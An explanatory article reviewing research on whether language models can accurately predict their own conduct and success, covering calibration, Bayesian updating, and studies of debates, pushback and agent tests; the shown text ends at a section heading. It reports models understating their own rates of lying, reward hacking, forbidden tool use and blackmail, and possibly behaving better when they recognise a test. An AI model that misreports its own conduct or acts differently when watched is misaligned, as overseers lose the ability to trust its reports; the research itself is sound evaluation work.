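# How far a language model's estimates of its own future conduct can be trusted

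## What counts as moving a self-estimate against the evidence?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Developers turn such models into chat assistants and, increasingly, into agents, which act through tools such as a code editor or a booking system. People can ask these systems about themselves, such as how often they would drop a correct answer if the user kept insisting it was wrong, or how likely they are to fix a particular bug.

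A self-report is any answer a model gives about itself. A self-estimate is a self-report that gives a probability or a rate, stated in words. Anyone can check a self-estimate by putting the model in the situation many times and counting how often the behavior occurs. Self-estimates are appealing mostly because asking a question costs almost nothing, while a long test of an agent with tools and a simulated customer is expensive to build and run. If the answers were reliable, developers could also ask about situations they cannot stage.

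A model's self-estimates depend on context, meaning everything in its input when it answers, including instructions, earlier turns, documents and its own previous output. Some of this dependence is appropriate, since a model that has just read a record of its own failures should answer differently from one that has not. A self-estimate moves against the evidence when it goes up although new information supports a lower value, or down although the information supports a higher one. Such moves are hard to spot because the same drop in an estimate can be a mistake in one experiment and a correct forecast in another.

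### Forecasts of success and forecasts of conduct

To answer the question about the bug, the model has to forecast success, meaning whether its work will meet an outside standard such as a test suite, an answer key or a debate judge's decision. The question about pushback calls for a forecast of conduct, or what the model will choose to do, such as lie, comply, cheat or refuse.

Research on self-estimates grew out of an early finding about how well models predict whether they will answer correctly. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained an added output on their models to give the probability of answering a question correctly, and compared it with the share of 30 sampled answers that were correct. The larger models' probabilities matched those shares well on trivia questions, which the training used, but often poorly on new kinds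 of task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to whole coding tasks, where success takes a long chain of edits and commands.

A model can wrongly predict its own success because it has a fact wrong, which has little to do with self-knowledge. For example, a model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will also expect to answer a question about it correctly. Among its nine tests of behaviour, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) distinguishes between those that depend only on the model's response, such as whether it issues a forbidden command, and those that also depend on an answer key, such as its score on an exam question.

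Forecasts of conduct raise two problems that forecasts of task success do not. The accurate answer may be embarrassing ("I would lie in a third of these cases"), and the answer can also work as a promise. A model that has written "I would not share the password" may well keep to it because the sentence is now in its context, whereas predicting that a patch will pass its tests does not make it pass. Results about one kind of forecast therefore do not automatically apply to the other, and overconfidence about bugs is not evidence that a model understates how often it lies.

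### How people ask

Researchers can ask a model for a self-estimate before, during or after a task. Kaddour and colleagues did all three with 100 programming tasks. Before the work began, the estimating agent could read the code but not run or change it. During the work, it assessed the attempt after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, so it was judging completed work and forecasting only the unknown test results. The estimating agent ran on the same underlying model as the agent that did the work, but could have different instructions and information, so "self" here means the trained model rather than one particular conversation.

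The form of the question also varies. In their plainest version, Blandfort and Pawar asked the model in how many out of 100 situations like the one described it would take the action. They also used a forced choice, in which the model read two situations and named the one where it was more likely to act. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) had models rate on a scale how much they agreed with statements of intention, for example that they intended to flip cards carefully in a risky card game.

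Only a percentage estimate gives a specific rate. An answer of "strongly agree" doesn't correspond to any particular percentage, and a model that picks situation A over situation B could have rates of 2% and 1%, or of 90% and 60%. Agreement scales and forced choices can still show whether a model's answers identify its riskier situations, and a forced choice has the advantage that the model never has to state an incriminating number.

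Whatever the form of the question, a careful experimenter also asks the model the same question about capable AI agents in general, called the generic-agent question. If the answer to that question predicts the model's conduct just as well as the answer about "you", then the answer about "you" gives no sign of privileged access, meaning information about itself that a model can use and an outside observer with the same behavioural data cannot.

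### How people count

The model's estimate is compared with the measured rate, which is the share of repeated trials in which the model showed the behaviour. The trials are repeated because a model normally picks each next word partly at random, and can refuse in one run and comply in the next when given the same input, so a single run cannot show that an estimate of 30% was wrong.

Trials cost money, so samples are often small. To measure how often a model drops a correct answer under pushback, Blandfort and Pawar used 20 questions per academic subject and counted only those the model had first answered correctly. They ran eight episodes per task to test whether an airline-booking agent would break company policy.

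When a sample is small, the measured rate can be far from the true rate. If a model takes some action in 8 of 20 runs, the measured rate is 40%, but a standard 95% interval (Wilson's method) runs from about 22% to 61%. A model that takes an action 10% of the time has about a one in eight chance of not taking it at all in 20 runs. For a result of 0 in 20, the usual textbook interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the action never happens. That interval relies on an approximation for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian intervals, or better-suited classical ones, because model tests rarely supply the many independent samples that the approximation needs.

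### Level and order

Calibration means that stated probabilities match measured rates, so events called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher estimates to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not, even if the estimates are too high or too low overall. Signed bias is the average of estimate minus measured rate, so a negative value means the estimates are too low on average.

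These can easily differ. The invented numbers below are for three models that estimate how often they would cave to pushback in four subjects. For simplicity, all three have the same measured rates.

| Subject | Measured rate | Model A estimates | Model B estimates | Model C estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 10% | 40% | 2% | 70% |
| Law | 30% | 40% | 6% | 50% |
| Chemistry | 50% | 40% | 10% | 30% |
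| Statistics | 70% | 40% | 14% | 10% |
| Signed bias | | 0 | −32 points | 0 |
| Order of subjects | | none | correct | reversed |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, because the things it calls 40% likely happen, taken together, 40% of the time. But its estimates are useless for deciding which subject to worry about. Model B greatly understates every rate but ranks the subjects correctly, and anyone with a few measured rates could correct its estimates by multiplying them by five. Model C shows why signed bias is not enough on its own. Its errors cancel out, but its estimates are off by 40 points on average and would lead a reader to worry about history when the problem is in statistics.

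Something similar happens with real systems. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, review finished patches. Its average estimate of success was 73%, but only 35% of the patches worked. When they told it to look for bugs before answering, its estimates dropped by about 11 points on patches that worked and 12 points on patches that failed. This improved calibration but not discrimination, which they measured as the chance that a working patch receives a higher estimate than a failed one (0.5 is coin-flipping). Discrimination went from 0.58 to 0.55. A statistical correction fitted to the original estimates removed nearly all of the calibration error without any bug hunt. Because discrimination was so weak, the corrected estimates are probably near 35% for almost every patch, which is the same pattern as Model A.

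A fall in a self-estimate does not by itself show that the model has learned something, even when it brings the estimate closer to the truth. A model that lowers all its estimates will also appear more accurate wherever it used to be overconfident.

### A worked update

Here is an illustration of what the evidence can demand. It is arithmetic, not a claim about how any model computes its answers.

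A model is asked how often it would take some forbidden action, and it answers 5%. It then reads a record of 20 comparable runs and sees that it took the action in 8 of them. What should it answer now?

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives an answer once someone specifies how firm the 5% was. A convenient way to write down uncertainty about an unknown rate is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b), and it behaves roughly like a memory of a past occurrences and b past non-occurrences. Beta(1, 19) has a mean of 1/20, or 5%. New runs add to the two counts, so k occurrences in n runs give

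Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

Observing 8 occurrences in 20 runs updates a Beta(1, 19) prior to Beta(9, 31), which raises the mean from 5% to 9/40, or 22.5%. A model that starts with this prior should therefore answer around 22%. An answer of 12% has moved in the right direction but not far enough, while an answer of 2% has moved in the wrong direction.

The 22.5% is soft, because it depends on counting the original answer as worth 20 earlier runs. If it were worth 100, as Beta(5, 95), the updated mean would be 13/120, about 11%. If it were worth only two, as Beta(0.1, 1.9), the mean would be about 37%. The direction is much firmer. For any Beta prior the updated mean is a weighted average of the old estimate and the new rate,

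(a + k)/(a + b + n) = w · a/(a + b) + (1 − w) · k/n, with w = (a + b)/(a + b + n),

and so it lands between 5% and 40% however stubborn the prior. The record is also hard to wave away as bad luck: at a true rate of 5%, 20 independent runs would produce 8 or more occurrences about three times in a million.

An exception is possible. Someone who gave a 97% probability to a rate of exactly 2%, and a 3% probability to a rate of exactly 100%, would also start with an estimate near 5%. The record rules out 100%, which leaves 2%. There is little reason to think a model's 5% reflects beliefs like these, but the number alone doesn't rule them out.

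Models may move self-estimates the wrong way because they update badly on everything. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, gave models part of a patient's data, obtained a probability of diabetes, and then revealed the rest. For every model, the second probability differed from the one Bayes' rule yields from the model's own first probability and its own view of how likely the new data were with and without the disease. For all but GPT-4o, the probability given with more information predicted the diagnosis worse than the one given with less. The researchers read these probabilities from the models' output scores, since the models often refused to state one in words, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact size of these errors may not hold today. But the experiment suggests a control for any claim that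 models are especially bad at updating about themselves, which is to show the model the same record under another model's name and see whether the estimate goes wrong there too.

### When a lower answer might be right

The model that went from 5% to 2% may have a defence if the record comes from a different setting. Suppose all 8 occurrences come from runs in which the instructions urged the model to win by any means, and the present instructions don't. The record then has little bearing on the present question, but that alone only justifies staying at 5%. For 2% to be reasonable, there has to be evidence in the record for a lower value. For example, the record might show that the action occurs only under that sort of pressure, when the original 5% had allowed for the pressure being present.

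Reading the record may also change what the model does next. A model that has just seen how often it caved may start holding its ground, and an estimate of 2% could then be right. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a way of behaving tended to adopt it without being told to. In their test of caving to social pressure, the models' conduct in conversations that contained the questionnaire did not carry over to conversations without it. Blandfort and Pawar found a stronger version of the problem with fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a chosen set of examples. Training models on their own behavioural records changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict.

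This defence works less well for forecasts of success, because a model cannot gain the ability to fix the bug just by deciding to, the way it can in effect decide to stop caving. Reading about past failures might still make it check its work.

Both defences are claims about behaviour, so measurement can settle them, provided that the estimate and the behaviour come from the same context. If the estimate comes from a conversation that includes the record and the runs come from conversations without it, the experimenter can't tell whether a gap between them reflects a bad estimate or a real change in conduct. One clean design is to copy the conversation just after the model reads the record, then ask one copy for the estimate and give the others the task. The question can't influence the copies that do the task, because it isn't in their context. If the question would always come before the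 task in real use, though, those copies should include it too. The experimenter then repeats the procedure without the record.

### The four possible results

That makes two estimates and two measured rates, one of each with the record and one of each without. Suppose that without the record the model estimates 5% and acts in 40% of runs. Adding the record can then have these results:

| | Behaviour stays at 40% | Behaviour changes |
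|---|---|---|
| Estimate stays at 5% | The record had no visible effect, and the old understatement remains. | The estimate missed the change. It may still become accurate by accident, if behaviour happens to fall to 5%. |
| Estimate changes | A rise corrects part of the error. A fall to 2% is movement against the evidence. | If behaviour also falls to about 2%, the fall was a good forecast. If behaviour rises to 60%, the estimate went the wrong way while the problem grew. |

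A wrong-way movement is easiest to establish in the bottom left cell. People who rely on the model's answers can most easily overlook the top right cell, because a model whose rate has doubled under new instructions can still answer 5%, with nothing in the answer to signal the change. The bottom right cell can't be interpreted from a single situation. One forecast may come true by luck, or because the model acted to match it. Only a set of estimates that rise and fall with behaviour across many situations would suggest something better than either.

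Sample size limits all four readings. With 20 runs on each side, a drop from 8 occurrences to 5 could easily be due to chance, so a finding that the behaviour stayed the same often means only that the experiment was too small to show a change.

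## Do models predict their own conduct better than an outsider would?

Chat assistants resemble each other, so a model with only a general idea of how they behave can still predict its own conduct fairly well.

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models know anything about themselves beyond that. They ran twelve model entries from six labs through nine behavioural tests and compared fifteen ways of predicting the results. Six of the entries are small or mid-sized models, such as Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5.4-nano. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered twice, once without step-by-step reasoning and once with a little.

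Eight of the tests concern conduct. They measure how often the model

- drops a correct exam answer because the user insists on another one (pushback)
- picks an exam answer it believes to be wrong because that answer earns more points (reward hacking)
- decides differently about loans, jobs or parole depending on the applicant's age, sex or race (DiscrimEval)
- asserts something it doesn't believe when its instructions push it to (MASK)
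- uses a forbidden tool under mounting pressure although a safe one would do (PropensityBench)
- breaks an airline's policy for an insistent customer
- hands that customer over to a human
- blackmails someone, leaks secrets or lets a person die when its goals are under threat (agentic misalignment).

The ninth test, accuracy on exam questions, concerns success, and serves as a comparison.

### One prediction, step by step

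The pushback test uses questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 academic subjects. Each subject is one condition, a kind of situation with its own measured rate.

When asked in how many of 100 such situations it would change its answer, Llama-3.3-70B replied 0 for every subject. It did change its answers, more often in some subjects than in others. When the researchers showed it the exact questions and asked again, its estimates varied and had a correlation of +0.20 with the measured rates. The average rate at which the other models changed their answers in each subject was a better predictor, with a correlation of +0.37.

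A correlation of +1 means the estimates rise and fall exactly in step with the measured rates, and 0 means they have no linear relation to them. The researchers gave 0 to any set of identical answers, such as Llama's zeros. Correlation ignores the overall level of the estimates, so Model B in the earlier table would get +1 and Model A would get 0. The researchers measured signed bias separately.

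The researchers chose the wording of each question using some of the conditions, wrote down what they expected, and then scored the remaining conditions once. This matters because anyone who tries many wordings will find one that seems to work. Of their thirteen expectations, nine held, one held in part and three failed.

### What more information adds

These are the average correlations over all tests and models:

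| What the predictor had | The model, about itself | The same question about AI agents in general | Another predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 (average of other models' answers about themselves) |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | not asked | +0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 (average of other models' answers about themselves) |
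| Other models' measured rates in the same conditions | | | +0.53 (a plain average, with no question to any model) |

When the models had only a description, their answers about themselves were almost useless for identifying the riskier conditions. Their predictions improved when they were shown the test items, but even a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in measured rates. Explaining how the behaviour would be scored, without showing any items, did not improve predictions.

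The form of the question also mattered. Models that were given only the descriptions and had to name the riskier of two situations reached +0.22, nearly as high as when they were given the exact items and asked directly.

With the exact items in view, the question about a generic agent did as well as the question about "you", so none of this extra accuracy depended on asking the model about itself. The difference was 0.03 in favour of the generic question, with a 95% interval from 0.10 in its favour to 0.03 against it. Any advantage the models had in predicting themselves here was very small.

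Claude Sonnet 4 read each model's measured history and predicted the remaining rates better than the model itself did from the same record, but this may just be because Sonnet 4 is a better reader than some of the models. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also had each of the six smaller models make predictions from the records of all six. The average correlation was +0.24 when models used their own records and +0.25 when they used the others', so they gained no advantage from reading their own.

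The +0.35 from other models' answers is also weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks. Averaging several predictors cancels out some of their individual errors, so a group can beat one model's answer about itself even if that model has some private information. A fairer test is whether one model's answers fit its own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour. On the exact items, the answers fitted the model's own behaviour at +0.27 and other models' behaviour at +0.25.

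The +0.53 differs in that it requires someone to have tested other models under the same conditions. This average doesn't exist for situations that nobody has staged, which are the ones people most want to ask a model about. The researchers use it to estimate how much behaviour the models have in common, not as a standard that a self-estimate must meet.

For a situation that hasn't been staged, the realistic alternative to asking the model is to build a mock version. The researchers also tested this approach. One model wrote 25 short scenarios for each condition from the description, the model under test played each one twice, and a third model judged its conduct. This method used the most resources of any in the study but reached only +0.14 on average. It did best on agentic misalignment, at +0.56. That score fell to +0.27 when the scenario writer could see the real test material, because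 the new scenarios copied the look of an email inbox but rarely recreated the pressure that led to the bad choice. Asking about the exact items can therefore predict more than a poorly built test, while using fewer resources.

### Where there was anything to know

Weak self-prediction could have two causes other than a lack of self-knowledge. The measured rates might be too noisy for anyone to predict, or the models might behave so similarly that there is nothing distinctive about any one of them to predict.

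Blandfort and Pawar account for noise by estimating a ceiling, the correlation a perfect predictor would get. They simulate repeated measurements from the observed rates and sample sizes, check how well one simulated set agrees with another, and take the square root of that agreement as the ceiling. For example, if repeated measurements agree at 0.81, a predictor that knew the true rates would reach only 0.9. They drop any combination of model and test with agreement below 0.5. When models were shown the exact test items, their self-predictions typically reached 27% of the ceiling, while predictions based on the average of other models' behaviour reached 69%.

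To find out how much of a model's behaviour is its own, they use the formula

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the ceiling. If r is 0.45 and c is 0.9, three quarters of the measurable variation is specific to the model. This is an upper limit on what a model could know about itself, since some of that variation may be stable without the model having any way to report it.

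The share is about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because all the models find the same subjects hard, and about 0.10 for reward hacking, so a failure to show self-knowledge on these two tests means very little. It is about 0.97 for breaking airline policy, 0.76 for DiscrimEval and 0.62 for PropensityBench, so on those tests the models had plenty to know about themselves.

The airline test is one of the weakest measurements because it has only seven scored conditions. With so few points, unrelated numbers produce a correlation beyond ±0.5 about one time in four. The label "exact items" also overstates what the model is shown in this test. It sees only how the conversation opens and has to forecast a long exchange with a customer who keeps pushing, so it could know its own habits well and still predict the exchange badly.

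DiscrimEval is more informative because each case is a single yes-or-no decision, the model sees everything that defines it, and there are 33 conditions. When shown the items, the models predicted their own pattern of bias at +0.26, and their answers to the generic-agent question again predicted it exactly as well.

The study's best evidence that asking a model adds information comes from DiscrimEval and pushback. After the researchers removed what the other models' behaviour could predict, the models' answers about the exact items still carried a little information, with figures of +0.15 on DiscrimEval and +0.21 on pushback. Across all tests the figure was +0.12, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.20. But a model could get this information by reading the items well, without knowing anything about itself, so the result is consistent with self-knowledge but doesn't establish it.

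In the preliminary runs, models that saw the exact exam questions predicted their own scores better than those of other models that the researchers named. This may not show self-knowledge, because when a model predicted another model's score, its answer fitted its own score (+0.28) better than the other model's (+0.21). Each model probably in effect tried the exam question and reported how hard it had been, regardless of whose score it was asked to predict. That is a kind of inside information, but about success rather than conduct, and the advantage nearly disappeared in the final scoring.

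### Asking about "you" lowers the answer

Asking models about "you" rather than about AI agents in general did consistently make their estimates more flattering. On the six tests where a high rate means harm, estimates about "you" were 15 points lower when the models had only a description and 9 points lower when they had the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they were 7 points higher with a description and 2 points higher with the exact items. On DiscrimEval, where neither direction is flattering, the wording made almost no difference. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results and present it as descriptive. They had predicted only that the models' estimates about themselves would be too low on average, which held on all eight tests the prediction covered.

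A lower answer is not necessarily a worse one. This table gives the signed bias of both questions, in percentage points, when the models had only a description:

| Test | "You" | "AI agents in general" |
|---|---|---|
| Pushback | −8 | +5 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
| Breaking airline policy | −12 | −5 |
| PropensityBench | −42 | −35 |
| MASK (lying) | −34 | −19 |
| Agentic misalignment | −33 | −17 |
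| Exam accuracy | −8 | −15 |

For reward hacking, the average estimate about "you" was almost exactly right, while the average estimate about agents in general was far too high. For lying and blackmail, both averages were too low, and the one about "you" was much further off. Across all the tests, estimates about "you" were typically off by 25 points and estimates about agents in general by 27. Asking about agents in general therefore removes most of the average underestimate but doesn't make individual estimates more accurate.

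The kind of answer also changed. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, the researchers kept the description the same and changed only whom the last question was about. On 72% of the questions about "you", the models answered exactly 0, compared with 49% of the questions about a typical assistant. Replies about "you" tended to state a policy, such as "I would not", while replies about AI assistants tended to estimate a frequency. Some of the replies about assistants included the reasoning that assistants give a lot of weight to a confident user.

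Models understated their own conduct most on PropensityBench, where every model entry answered 0 for every condition. This was correct for GPT-5.5 and for Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning switched on, which never used the forbidden tool in any of the ten conditions. The other nine entries used it about 42% of the time on average. The correlation scores leave out models whose behaviour never varied, so they don't count a correct "never", which is a real gap in the method. But since all twelve entries gave the same answer, a reader can't tell from the answers alone which were correct.

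The smaller models also answered 0 when the researchers asked about another named model, so self-protection does not fully explain these zeros. Only the question about AI agents in general got graded answers.

More detail about the test could make the understatement worse. When the researchers explained that reward hacking meant choosing a wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average estimate fell from 75% to 0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%. In the final scoring, the average bias on reward hacking went from −2 points to −21 with the exact items. Nothing in the added material suggested that the behaviour was rare, so this comes close to moving against the evidence, though the clearer description may have changed which act the models thought the question was about.

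### Could the models be withholding what they know?

If models have accurate information about their rates but don't report it when asked directly, a question that doesn't require them to admit to a specific behaviour should reveal it. Survey researchers use such a technique with people, called the list experiment. Respondents see a list of behaviours and report only how many apply to them. Some lists include a sensitive behaviour that others leave out, and the difference between the average counts gives its rate.

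Blandfort and Pawar tried this with the six smaller models on four tests, using about half of their allotted prediction calls. The average correlation was 0.00, with an interval from −0.09 to +0.10. Other ways of making an admission easier worked only for single models. Casual slang plus a remark that models do this all the time got useful answers about PropensityBench from Llama 4 Maverick (+0.47), but all zeros or noise from the others. Pushing models to give more nonzero answers generally made the correlations worse.

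This is evidence against the idea that a model's polite refusal hides accurate self-knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't rule out deliberate misreporting, since a model could also misreport on the list.

Pushback is an odd exception, because asking a model whether it would change its answer doesn't sound incriminating. Some models' graded answers were inverted, in that they rated themselves firmest in the subjects where they gave in most, as Model C did in the earlier table. A stable inversion is still informative to anyone who knows about it, so the researchers used some of the subjects to learn whether to flip a model's answers and tested the rule on the rest. For forced choices between exact items, the correlation on pushback rose from +0.23 to +0.35. But answers to the generic question also improved, from +0.13 to +0.18, which suggests that the inversion is not specific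 to questions about the model itself. On most other tests, flipping made the results slightly worse.

### Do larger models know themselves better?

Blandfort and Pawar found no sign that models predict their own conduct better than an outsider would. On the tests they could compare, the frontier models' self-estimates were 0.02 better than those of the smaller models, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. Reasoning improved predictions from the exact items for two of the three frontier models, and it also improved answers to the generic question.

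This result is weaker than the others. The interval is wide enough to include a sizeable improvement, and across the twelve entries, those with higher exam scores tended to give better self-estimates (a correlation of 0.48, which could be chance with so few models). The comparison also uses only four tests. Two of them, exam accuracy and reward hacking, had almost nothing model-specific to predict, so a model with excellent self-knowledge would have had little chance to show it.

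The researchers had to leave out the agentic tests because the frontier models' rates there were often zero throughout. They also point out that a zero may be misleading, because a model may behave well when it recognises a test. None of their controls can detect this. In that case the measured rate would be a poor guide to what the model does in real use, and a self-estimate that is accurate for real use could look wrong.

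*AgentHabit* (2026) reports more favourable results for somewhat newer models. It compares how 14 models act on everyday agent tasks with what they report about themselves when asked each question ten times with the answer options shuffled. The models named their own most common behaviour on 50.9% of the dimensions tested, where random answers would get 33.3%. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 69.6%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 34.8%, barely above chance. Larger models didn't always do better. Claude Opus 5 did worse than Claude Sonnet 5, and the smallest of three Gemma 4 models did better than the largest.

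The result shows that some self-reports contain information about conduct, but without the generic-agent question as a control, it can't show whether that information is about the model itself.

### Training a model on its own record

Developers might be able to teach self-knowledge to models that lack it. Blandfort and Pawar measured four models' tendency to answer yes regardless of a question's content, using 151 categories of short questions, and then fine-tuned each model to predict its own rate. This tendency differs a lot between models, so general knowledge about assistants doesn't help much in predicting it. Each training example showed the model several questions and asked how many of 100 similar questions it would answer yes to. The correct reply was the model's measured rate.

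The training raised the correlation between each model's predictions and its own tendency on categories that the training had left out. The correlation went from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama-3.3-70B and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

But the training also shifted the tendency itself, by 0.27 in Llama and by 0.05 in Gemma-4-31B. A model that learns its old rates therefore partly describes how it behaved before training. Developers can measure the new rates and retrain the model on them, but that changes it again. The rates may stabilize after a few rounds if each change is small, as Gemma's nearly did after one, but this isn't guaranteed.

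The gains also stayed close to what the models had practised. The researchers found no consistent improvement on pushback or exam accuracy. Gemma's self-estimates on DiscrimEval improved by 0.41, but the training had also made Gemma more typical, so the average of other models' behaviour became 0.12 better at predicting it. That leaves about 0.29 that could be new self-knowledge. For the other three models, the corresponding figure was between 0.07 and 0.14.

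They also tried a training method from Binder and colleagues' *Looking Inward* (2025), which teaches a model to predict features of its next response to a single prompt, such as the second word. Llama's accuracy at this rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its self-estimates across situations barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. Being able to predict one reply evidently doesn't give a model a usable estimate of how often it does something across many conversations.

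### Questionnaires and promises

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared models' conduct with broader self-reports than a percentage. The researchers took statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness from psychological questionnaires and rewrote them as statements about giving advice, such as recommending that an upset person try to see the other side. Each of 25 models rated its agreement with the statements from 1 to 7. The models then advised users in realistic dilemmas based on the same statements, recommending one of two actions in each.

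For the comparison, the researchers kept only dilemmas in which fewer than 70% of human raters agreed on the better action. Otherwise, a model that values empathy might look inconsistent just for giving the obviously sensible answer when empathy was out of place.

All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most of them recommended the impulsive action more than half of the time. These results are hard to compare directly, because agreement ratings aren't percentages and the share of impulsive recommendations depends on how the dilemmas were written. The models' rankings are stronger evidence, because models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice. For some traits, individual models even acted less on the statements they agreed with more. Taubenfeld and colleagues caution that this indicates no predictive relation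 rather than a stable reversal, so inverting the self-ratings wouldn't reliably predict a model's conduct either.

Standard personality questionnaires are no better at predicting how agents behave. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) derives behavioural factors from records of agents at work and compares them with the models' scores on the Big Five, the most widely used personality scales. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value. Even extraversion and the factor for energetic behaviour, which ought to match, correlated at only 0.07. This may be partly because the Big Five describe human social life, and it isn't obvious what extraversion would mean for a coding agent.

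Whether a model keeps a promise is closer to what people deploying an agent would ask. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, asked three open-weight models how they would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to break it. They then gave each model a scenario from one of twelve regulated fields with a choice of actions, and challenged its decision. Another model rated the strength of the initial commitment from 1 to 5, and all 5,760 runs got a 4 or a 5.

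In the main condition, in which the models had a persona and memories of resisting pressure, they then broke the rules in 2.9% (Gemma 4 31B), 5.5% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and 6.2% (GLM-5.3-Flash) of runs. As forecasts, the promises were therefore right at least 93% of the time. But because every commitment was strong, the promises gave no indication of which models would break the rules more often, or in which runs. It also means that the gap between what the models promised and what they did is the same as the rate of rule-breaking, as Kang and colleagues note.

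Gemma's promises also stayed just as strong when removing the persona and the memories lowered its compliance from 97.1% to 91.2%. Making the promise may itself have helped the models keep to the rules, but the researchers did no runs without the opening question, so they could not measure any such effect.

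## Do models lower their forecasts when a contest or test goes badly?

A model can't win a debate or pass a test just by choosing to, as it can keep a promise, so its forecast of success should change with how well it is doing. A debater whose main argument has just failed should lower its estimate of winning, and a player who has recognised one sketch out of twenty should expect a low score.

Two groups of researchers tested this in studies published in 2025. Both concern success, not conduct.

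### The debate experiment

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions, such as whether voters should be able to recall US state governors. They ran the experiments between February and May 2025 with models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, which newer versions have since replaced.

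Each debate had three rounds: opening, rebuttal and closing. In each round, both models wrote their speeches without seeing the other's, though they could read all speeches from earlier rounds. After each speech, each model privately placed a bet from 0 to 100 to show how likely it thought it was to win, and explained its reasoning. No judge commented between rounds, so the speeches were the only evidence of how the debate was going.

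The average bet rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches. QwQ-32B's bets rose from 78.8% to 92.8%, and Gemma's from 67.5% to 88.3%. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell, from 65.4% to 64.0%. Both sides' final bets were above 50% in all 60 debates, and above 75% in 61.7% of them.

### Why the average has to stay at 50%

A debater that raises its estimated chance of winning isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose both sides start at 50%, and one moves to 70% after the rebuttals go well for it. That is reasonable as long as the other side, after reading the same exchange, drops to about 30%. If both move to 70%, their estimates add up to 140%. Only one side can win, so the estimates are 20 points too high on average, whichever side wins.

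The same reasoning works for a whole set of debates. If the estimates are calibrated, each side's average estimate equals the share of debates it wins. The two shares add up to 100%, so the average over both sides is 50% after every round, even if one model is stronger or one side of the motion is easier to argue. For example, if the side opposing the motion wins 70% of the time, its estimates should average 70% and its opponents' 30%.

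By this standard, which doesn't require deciding who won any of the debates, the models' forecasts were 23 points too high after the opening speeches and 33 points too high at the end.

Both sides of a debate can have good reason to put their chance of winning above 75%, though Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility. Each model had read its own latest speech but not its opponent's, so the two could be like poker players who each hold a strong hand. But this can't happen in most debates if the estimates are calibrated, because bets above 75% should win more than 75% of the time. In 37 of the 60 debates both final bets were above 75%, and in another 19 one was, which makes 93 such bets. Only one side can win each of those 56 debates, so at most 56 of the 93 bets, or 60%, can have won.

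The experiment can't show whether the models bet more on debates they won than on debates they lost, because Prasad and Nguyen didn't have reliable verdicts. Their panel of six AI judges was unanimous in only 38% of the debates, and it gave 72% of the wins to the side opposing the motion.

### Debating a copy

The researchers also had the models debate copies of themselves, and told them that the opponent was an equally competent copy. This makes 50% the right starting estimate for each model individually, if it has no reason to think its side of the motion is easier. They ran several versions:

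| Debate | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 10.3 |
| Against a copy | 64.1% | 75.2% | 11.1 |
| Against a copy, told that the chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 7.1 |
| Against a copy, with bets visible to both sides | 63.5% | 74.2% | 10.7 |
| Against a copy, told to consider why the opponent could win | 67.0% | 70.1% | 3.1 |
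| Against a copy, told to take another perspective | 71.0% | 76.7% | 5.7 |
| Against a copy, told that the opponent is highly skilled | 63.9% | 70.6% | 6.7 |

The third row is the most striking because the bets rose even though the prompt contained the correct answer. But the averages hide differences between models. The opening average of 50.0% includes Gemini 2.0 Flash at 36.3%, Qwen-Max at 43.3% and GPT-4o-mini at 57.1%. Gemini and Qwen-Max account for about half of the rise, and Gemini's increase to 53.9% was mostly a correction toward 50%. The other eight models rose from an average of about 52.6% to 56.9%, though two of them, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, started and ended at almost exactly 50%.

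The sentence about the 50% chance removed most of the overconfidence, but most models' estimates still drifted up slightly. This is a weak test of self-assessment, though, because a model can get a perfect score by repeating the number in its prompt.

The level of the bets is also less stable than the main results suggest. In a four-round version with five of the models, the opening bets averaged 49.7%. Prasad and Nguyen attribute this to which models took part, but the same five had averaged about 73% in the main debates, so something else must have lowered the level. The bets still rose by 9 points during the four-round debates.

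### Were the models just playing a part?

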